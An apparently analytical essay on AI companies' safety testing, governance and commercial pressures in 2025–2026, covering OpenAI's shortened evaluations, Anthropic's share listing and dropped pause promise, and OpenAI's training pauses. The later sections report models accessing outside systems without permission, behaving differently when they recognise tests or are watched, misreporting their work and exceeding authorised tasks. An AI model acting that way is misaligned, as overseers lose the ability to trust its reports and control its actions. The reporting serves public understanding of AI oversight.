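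### From months to days

Two weeks before the flattering update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models. The report cited eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some test periods lasted less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Windows Central quoted a person who was testing o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that April, as saying, "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster."

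The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change somewhat, because OpenAI spent those six months making the model safer as well as testing it. Automated tests had also become faster, but some tests cannot be sped up. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the process.

There were signs that OpenAI was doing less testing, as well as doing it faster. Developers can estimate what a determined misuser could achieve by training a model further on specialised material, such as biology data, and checking whether it becomes more dangerous. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave a result for GPT-4o instead. Testers also often received a checkpoint,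 an unfinished version of the model, and a former employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that no standard required the extra training.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, said it had little time to test o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR's warning that it had used only "simple agent scaffolds", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Hurried tests like this therefore tend to make a model look less capable than it is, and OpenAI's rules don't require safeguards for abilities that haven't been discovered.

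OpenAI has since given some outsiders much more time. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The first assessments cover training and OpenAI's internal use of its models, so they don't guarantee a minimum period for testing a finished model before launch.

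### The clause on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report, and dropped persuasion, the one category in which GPT-4o had scored above "low". OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies would cover it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a society-wide response, but he did not think this excused OpenAI. Ten days after the revision, the company released the flattering update. The old persuasion tests would probably not have caught it, because they measured changes in political opinion. Still, the timing shows how little of the formal safety process dealt with a chatbot's influence on its users. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework does cover harmful manipulation.

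The revision also added the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce any such change and share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's framework already allowed something similar.

Fortune (2025) highlighted the most alarming possibility, that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model because another lab had already released a similar one. The wording allows this, since the clause covers both capability levels. But the same framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so a rival's release alone would not have been enough to permit OpenAI's own. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* attributed the clause more generally to growing competitive pressure.

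OpenAI justified the clause in terms of marginal risk, meaning the danger its own release would add to what already exists. On this view, once a rival's model is available without safeguards, strict limits on ChatGPT mainly inconvenience honest users. Admitting in advance that a rule might be relaxed also has some merit. This clause requires a public announcement, whereas a company that had promised never to relax its standards might quietly rewrite them under pressure.

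The main weakness is that OpenAI judges most of the conditions itself, including whether the change would meaningfully increase the overall risk. A second model can add risk even when a similar one is already available, for example if one accepts requests that the other refuses or if ChatGPT reaches many more people. Several labs with the same clause could also lower their standards in turn. If three labs' safeguards scored 80, 70 and 40 on some scale, the first two could each drop to just above 40 and still truthfully claim to be more careful than the third.

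Rivals' conduct can also affect releases through OpenAI's ordinary safety review. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI tells it to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that other companies use. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce that the group has done so. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore make the group more willing to approve a release without OpenAI invoking the public clause.

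## Anthropic: from withholding a chatbot to filing for a stock market listing

OpenAI's rules let it consider a rival's weak safeguards when deciding on its own releases. Anthropic, one of those rivals, presents itself as built to resist that kind of pressure. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 to put safety first. They believed serious safety research required building advanced models, according to Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, so Anthropic had to buy the same expensive computing as the labs it worried about. It kept its first chatbot private in 2022. Four years later it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. By then it had promised to spend about eleven times that sum, nearly all of it on computing.

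### The chatbot Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had a version of Claude about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said the company held Claude back because releasing it might push other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive" in the same interview. Anthropic gave approved users access to Claude in March 2023 and opened Claude 2 to the general public that July.

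Outsiders took the delay seriously because Anthropic was giving up revenue every month that Claude stayed private. In October 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner co-wrote. The paper examined "costly signals", actions that make a stated intention believable because someone insincere would not want to bear the cost. It classed the delay as an instalment cost, one that the sender keeps paying and cannot recover later.

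Delaying Claude probably seemed a smaller sacrifice at the time than it does now. OpenAI's own staff expected little of ChatGPT, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to expect more from Claude. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would give up an uncertain product for safety, but weaker evidence of what it would do with billions of dollars clearly at stake.

Withholding Claude also failed to prevent a race. Amodei told TIME, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". If the reports about OpenAI's rush in November 2022 are right, a rumour about Claude was enough to start the competition that Anthropic had hoped to avoid. Anthropic's restraint delayed that competition by about three months. A public promise not to launch first might have delayed it longer by removing OpenAI's reason to hurry, although OpenAI might not have believed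 the promise.

### Investors who are also suppliers

Anthropic raised $7 billion in about a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024). In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

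As at OpenAI, much of the investors' money comes back to them as sales. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Anthropic had committed to paying Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Microsoft will therefore receive about nine times the maximum it agreed to invest in 2025.

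Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest early backers, also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. They brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters report summarised in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026). When Anthropic delays a model, both have less to sell. But Anthropic depends less on either of them than OpenAI did on Microsoft before 2025, because it can move work between several clouds.

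### Votes for the founders and the trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it published on 26 October, says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people affected by its conduct and against its public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law permits Anthropic's directors to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, but the duty to balance interests doesn't specify when they must do so.

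The company has divided its votes among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
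| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The trust is meant to have five members who have no financial stake in Anthropic and are experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. A spokesperson confirmed in 2023 for TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. But it can replace most of the directors, who can dismiss him. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Amodei cannot control it alone.

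During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. Anthropic's cloud partners have less formal power over it than investors usually have, since their Class N shares carry no vote. But Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either, and a trust that clashed with Anthropic's founders could face a staff revolt like the one that brought Altman back.

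Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also thought it looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The same could be said of the board's safety and risk committee. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

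The structure protects the founders from shareholders, but they still have their own interest in a high share price. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder holds more than 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal gain but leaves them with a reason to want the shares to do well.

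### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a safety framework in which it promised to pause development if its models became more capable than it could keep safe. This was a different kind of costly signal from the 2022 delay, because the company gave up nothing at first but would damage its reputation if it later broke the promise.

Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The new policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do by itself. It introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap of the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and may go to outside reviewers. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic would no longer pause on safety grounds if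 it lacked a significant lead over them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company no longer made sense if its competitors kept advancing. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. This argument is serious because a pause by one of several labs with similar models might delay dangerous capabilities by only a few months, and the lab that paused might lose the money and models it needed for research.

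Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objected that the company had replaced the only promise that could prevent a release with a system for documenting releases. Anthropic sets the new goals and grades its own progress. The article noted that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise. By December 2025, investors were negotiating a funding round that would value it at $300 billion, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), so keeping the promise could cost the company far more money than before.

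Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 is also hard to reconcile with its reasoning in 2022, when it held Claude back because it believed a release would make other labs hurry. If so, a pause should make them hurry a little less, and the policy change should make them hurry more. Anthropic could answer that nobody had started the race in 2022, whereas in 2026 several companies would have continued even if it had paused. That answer is reasonable, but it means the promise to pause was useful only while Anthropic was unlikely to have to keep it.

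Kaplan's explanation shows that competition influenced Anthropic's decision to change the policy, which is stronger evidence than suspicious timing alone. No published message shows that Anthropic made the change to protect revenue. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July, still has the appendix on competitors.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, exactly six weeks after it dropped the promise, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld the model from general release. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, says Anthropic considered the model too good at cyberattacks to release generally. Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before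 other people had models able to exploit them.

The obvious commercial cost of delaying Mythos was the revenue Anthropic could have earned by selling its best model to everyone who wanted it. Amodei later included the delay in a list of expensive safety decisions. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose list of Anthropic's failings included the change to the scaling policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the decisions on Amodei's list had substantial costs, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

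A security expert interviewed by the Washington Examiner (*Security expert*, 2026) called the warnings hype meant to help Anthropic corner the market. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made a milder version of this criticism, describing Anthropic's military work, cybersecurity programmes and policy campaigns as parts of a safety story that strengthens its market position.

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell helps advertise the next one, and Glasswing showcased Claude to large companies that could become bigger customers. But the publicity doesn't show that Anthropic invented the danger. If Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities, the companies testing it had the expertise to notice, and the rivals among them had a reason to say so. Withholding the model probably cost Anthropic money in the short term but improved its reputation, which makes it a weaker costly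 signal than the 2022 delay, even though much more revenue was at stake.

### The accounts in the prospectus

Anthropic's revenue was about 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. Its spending on computing nearly quadrupled, so it was a much smaller share of revenue.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
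| Revenue | 1.16 | 4.6 | 16.3 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 7.33 | 8.95 |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 201% | 159% | 55% |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 8.06 | 0.69 |

Many headlines gave Anthropic's loss for the first half of 2026 as $80.7 billion. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, recorded because investments that can convert into shares had risen in value along with the company. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It lost $567 million in the third, on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion.

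The difference arises partly because OpenAI serves about 1.08 billion free users, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which pay for the computing they use. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid according to how much they used Claude. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September.

Anthropic offers Claude to individuals, but mostly values them as a way to win their employers as customers. In its prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic called them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. It therefore has less reason than OpenAI to flatter people so that they come back every day. It also has more reason to release a better model every few months, because a software company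 can switch suppliers when a rival's model writes better code.

Anthropic's dependence on a few large customers makes that risk more serious. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many large clients had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The dependence eased in 2026, as the share of revenue from customers outside the five largest accounts rose from 64% in the first quarter to 79% in the third.

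### Fixed bills and variable income

Anthropic must reserve computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will use. The New York Times added up the agreements in the October prospectus and found that they could total $807 billion over about ten years. In an amended prospectus on 2 November, Anthropic put its obligations at $895.4 billion. That figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under contracts without a fixed price, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

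Anthropic can avoid some of these bills. Either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can cancel their agreement, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. But Reuters counted at least $518 billion in infrastructure commitments by Anthropic, and calculated that about 80% of that total was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

Suppose a lab earns $100, $80 of it from customers who pay by use, and spends $55 on computing and $45 on everything else. A rival then releases a better model, and those customers cut their use by a quarter.

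| | Before | After, if the lab can return unused computing | After, if the lab must pay for it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 | $80 |
| Computing | $55 | $44 | $55 |
| Other costs | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Result | $0 | $9 loss | $20 loss |

Fixed contracts more than double the loss in this example. They also make each extra sale more attractive, because the lab has already paid for the chips and keeps nearly all the revenue. The lab could use idle chips for safety research, but that would not bring in money to cover the contracts. The lab therefore has a strong incentive to fill its computing capacity with paying customers and to release the models that attract them.

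Anthropic described the same incentive to investors in a draft prospectus quoted in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It said that new models bring in use and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. The company also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled staff. Anthropic reported that safety received 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July, though a single week may not be typical.

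The bills are not yet urgent. About $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, close to the $67.8 billion Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz pointed out that it had spent very little of the money it had raised. Anthropic could delay a model for several months without running out of cash. After the first year, though, the remaining obligations would average about $92 billion a year if spread over nine years, so it needs to keep growing.

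### The delayed training run and the risk factors

Anthropic put off the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, though it expected the delay could reduce its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after four of its models got into outside companies' systems during tests. Anthropic blamed a testing partner that had left internet access switched on.

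Preventing theft protects the public from criminals who might copy a powerful model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so an investor interested only in profit might have approved the same delay. The suspended tests and exercises are somewhat better evidence of restraint, because they slowed the company's work without benefiting its business as directly.

Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the company's concern that there might be no insurer able to cover a disaster caused by AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them properly. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους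 επενδυτές* describes another listed risk, that competitive pressure could draw Anthropic away from its mission.

Companies list every risk they can think of before selling shares, because investors may sue over a danger they failed to mention, so these warnings aren't admissions of wrongdoing. They do show that Anthropic's lawyers considered a conflict between safety and revenue realistic enough to disclose. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, although Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

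### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range the company had set on 10 November. At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees. The shares opened at $111.50 and then fell somewhat. Anthropic itself expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the offering, and suppliers including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

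Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares and push the price down. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so a lower price would make it harder to keep them. Most existing holders also had to wait up to 180 days before they could sell all their shares, which gives them a particular interest in good news during the first half of 2027. But a company with more than $200 billion in cash has less need to please investors than one that must raise money again within a year.

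On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added. Soon afterwards he announced a delay of at least six weeks, which is consistent with this promise. But the promise is less specific than the one Anthropic had abandoned nine months earlier, and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

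### Do business customers reward safety?

Anthropic argues that safety and revenue support each other. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can control and understand. In the prospectus, the company said "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

Anthropic's growth is consistent with this claim but does not prove it. Customers who were already using Claude a year earlier had increased their spending roughly ninefold by September 2026. They may have valued its safety, or simply found that it wrote good code. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when its models were weaker in practice than rivals' models. If he is right, customers were responding mainly to capability.

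The third quarter also provides a rough test of whether business customers reward safety, because it included the Hugging Face break-in. If they strongly rewarded it, some should have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Yet OpenAI's revenue grew by about half from the second quarter to the third, and Anthropic's grew by 47%. A large effect would be hard to miss in these figures, but a small one could be hidden, because large companies can take months to change suppliers and Anthropic's own models had also got into other organisations' systems.

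In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic objected to Claude being used for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reported that Anthropic had warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand more protection in their contracts.

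Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. It continues to charge these customers while it investigates them, and it told investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue.

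## OpenAI's training pauses and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused training on its most capable models and then withheld a model it had planned to sell. At the time, it was losing almost $11 billion a quarter and preparing to list its shares. These decisions are the best evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevail, because each one slowed the company when it had strong reasons to hurry.

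### Two pauses and a cancelled launch

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after the discovery that its agents had reached outside systems without permission. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller ones. On 7 August, OpenAI had also concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack, so it stopped much of the work on Astra until staff could move it to more secure systems.

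OpenAI began releasing that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cyber capabilities at first. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, called the August pause admirable but said it had not settled whether the model was safe. Around half the time, Astra recognised that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

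The second pause began after OpenAI found on 20 September that an agent in training had again gone online without permission. The company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks testers had authorised without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

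The second fault was closely related to an improvement. GPT-6.1 was less likely than earlier models to give up before finishing a task, which customers would have liked. But a model that learns to push through obstacles may treat a user's limits as obstacles too. Jain said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that OpenAI considered the cancelled launch separate from the training pause.

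Training restarted on 1 October, so the second pause lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October and said it would train its leading models without internet access. It had built an "offline world" of stored web pages for them to practise on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company had also used AI agents to attack its own defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. OpenAI did not say which improvements would justify reconnecting the models.

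OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. It rated both Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had sold with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

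| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs; sales of existing models |
| Late September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Sales of existing models |
| 28 September to 17 November | Release of a new Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and smaller models; training from 1 October |
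| From 1 October | Live internet access during frontier training | Training on stored web pages |

### What the delay cost

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the cancellation. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 some time in October, so customers got a new Astra between two and a half and just under seven weeks late.

OpenAI had other new models to sell in the meantime. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and the company had launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Even with the delay, OpenAI replaced its leading model after about 11 weeks.

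The sales OpenAI lost by delaying GPT-6.1 may have been small compared with its ordinary losses. Its September revenue was equivalent to almost $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. If GPT-6.1 would have raised that by 5%, a delay of 17 to 47 days cost roughly $120 million to $320 million in sales, about as much as OpenAI was losing every one to three days. The 5% is only an assumption, but even at 15%, the lost sales would equal less than ten days of ordinary losses.

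Competition from rivals may have done OpenAI more lasting damage. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 62 on that index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 57 for GPT-6 Astra. While it withheld GPT-6.1, OpenAI was competing for business customers with a weaker model than it might have had, and some who left may not return. This loss can't be measured because GPT-6.1's score is unknown.

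The training pauses probably cost more than the cancelled launch. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It spent an average of about $740 million on research every two weeks in 2025, and probably more by August 2026, but only part of this work stopped, and some of the idle chips could do other jobs. When it cancelled the launch, OpenAI kept GPT-6.1's expensive underlying model for use in later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

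Other bad news from the same months is harder to connect with the delay. OpenAI would have made large quarterly losses even if it had released GPT-6.1 on time. Bloomberg (2026) reported that by 17 November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. The valuation was lower than the roughly $1.4 trillion under discussion earlier in the autumn, but the October correction to OpenAI's run rate is a more obvious reason for the fall than the delay. Bloomberg did not link the later listing to GPT-6.1. Investors were still willing to negotiate after the cancellation, so they evidently did not regard a withheld model as a disaster.

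### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI may have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its safety process worked. After the flattering GPT-4o update, the company had promised to treat deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. GPT-6.1 is the clearest known case of OpenAI keeping that promise. OpenAI's researchers found the model's faults before the public did, and managers gave up a planned launch because of them. Staff were also more worried than they had been a year earlier. Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face break-in had begun a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling safely.

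Withholding GPT-6.1 also made commercial sense, and a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, where customers would have given it access to their files and software. An agent that misreports its work or uses an outside service without asking is both unsafe and a bad product. Enterprise customers brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, and a few expensive mistakes could have driven them to Anthropic.

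OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra makes this explanation more convincing. The main doubts about that model concerned cyberattacks on third parties and behaviour that tests might fail to reveal, and OpenAI sold it with restrictions. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, whose known faults would have directly affected paying customers. Two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra may have been adequate, but the difference is what one would expect if OpenAI gave extra weight to customers' interests.

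OpenAI also had legal and political reasons for caution. It announced the cancellation a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). A Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue agents that week. Florida's attorney general, whose state had sued OpenAI in June, had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. If GPT-6.1 had then caused similar trouble for a customer, the customer's lawyers could have used OpenAI's test results to show that the company knew of the problem.

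Legal exposure explains the timing and publicity of the announcement better than it explains OpenAI's later conduct. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra the same week California sued it, so lawsuits alone did not stop it from launching powerful models.

In this case, safety, customers' interests and legal advice all favored waiting, which made the decision much easier. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a harder test because users liked the flattery, and OpenAI released it. A model that customers find reliable but that puts other people at risk would be an even harder test.

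### Were rivals slowing down too?

A lab loses less by waiting if its competitors also wait, but in August OpenAI's competitors did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called OpenAI's slowdown a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Anthropic replied that it was still committed to scaling safely and that its existing safeguards prevented such behaviour.

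OpenAI and Anthropic moved closer together in September. On the 6th, Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On the 12th, Amodei wrote in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same.

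Both companies' rivals still launched products. Anthropic and Google overtook GPT-6 Astra on some measures while OpenAI had no new Astra to release. Anthropic announced its own training delay only on 30 November, two months after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 and 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, but had continued to update its existing lines in recent months. OpenAI may have hoped in September that others would follow, but it could not have relied on their doing so.

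Calls for everyone to slow down are weaker evidence of restraint than a withheld product. A lab that makes such a call gives up little unless its competitors agree, and if they do, it keeps its place in the market. Even so, the proposals became more specific in November. On the 22nd, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that he gave no figure for the first limit and no date. Altman endorsed the proposal.

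The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is useful for comparing models during pre-training, the first stage of training. It is much less useful for measuring what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, which can teach it to game its rewards. Pachocki also wanted to use other measurements, and the agreement would depend heavily on which ones.

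Amodei asked for legislation in his second essay, on 30 November, because he thought voluntary measures would not bind every company. He wanted companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and regulators to be able to ban dangerous releases, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems should exceed human intelligence.

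### The assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November, the day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI named the four organisations that would carry out its first embedded assessments. METR and Apollo Research were already well-known evaluators. Transluce also tests AI models, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; conversations mainly with approved staff |
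| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

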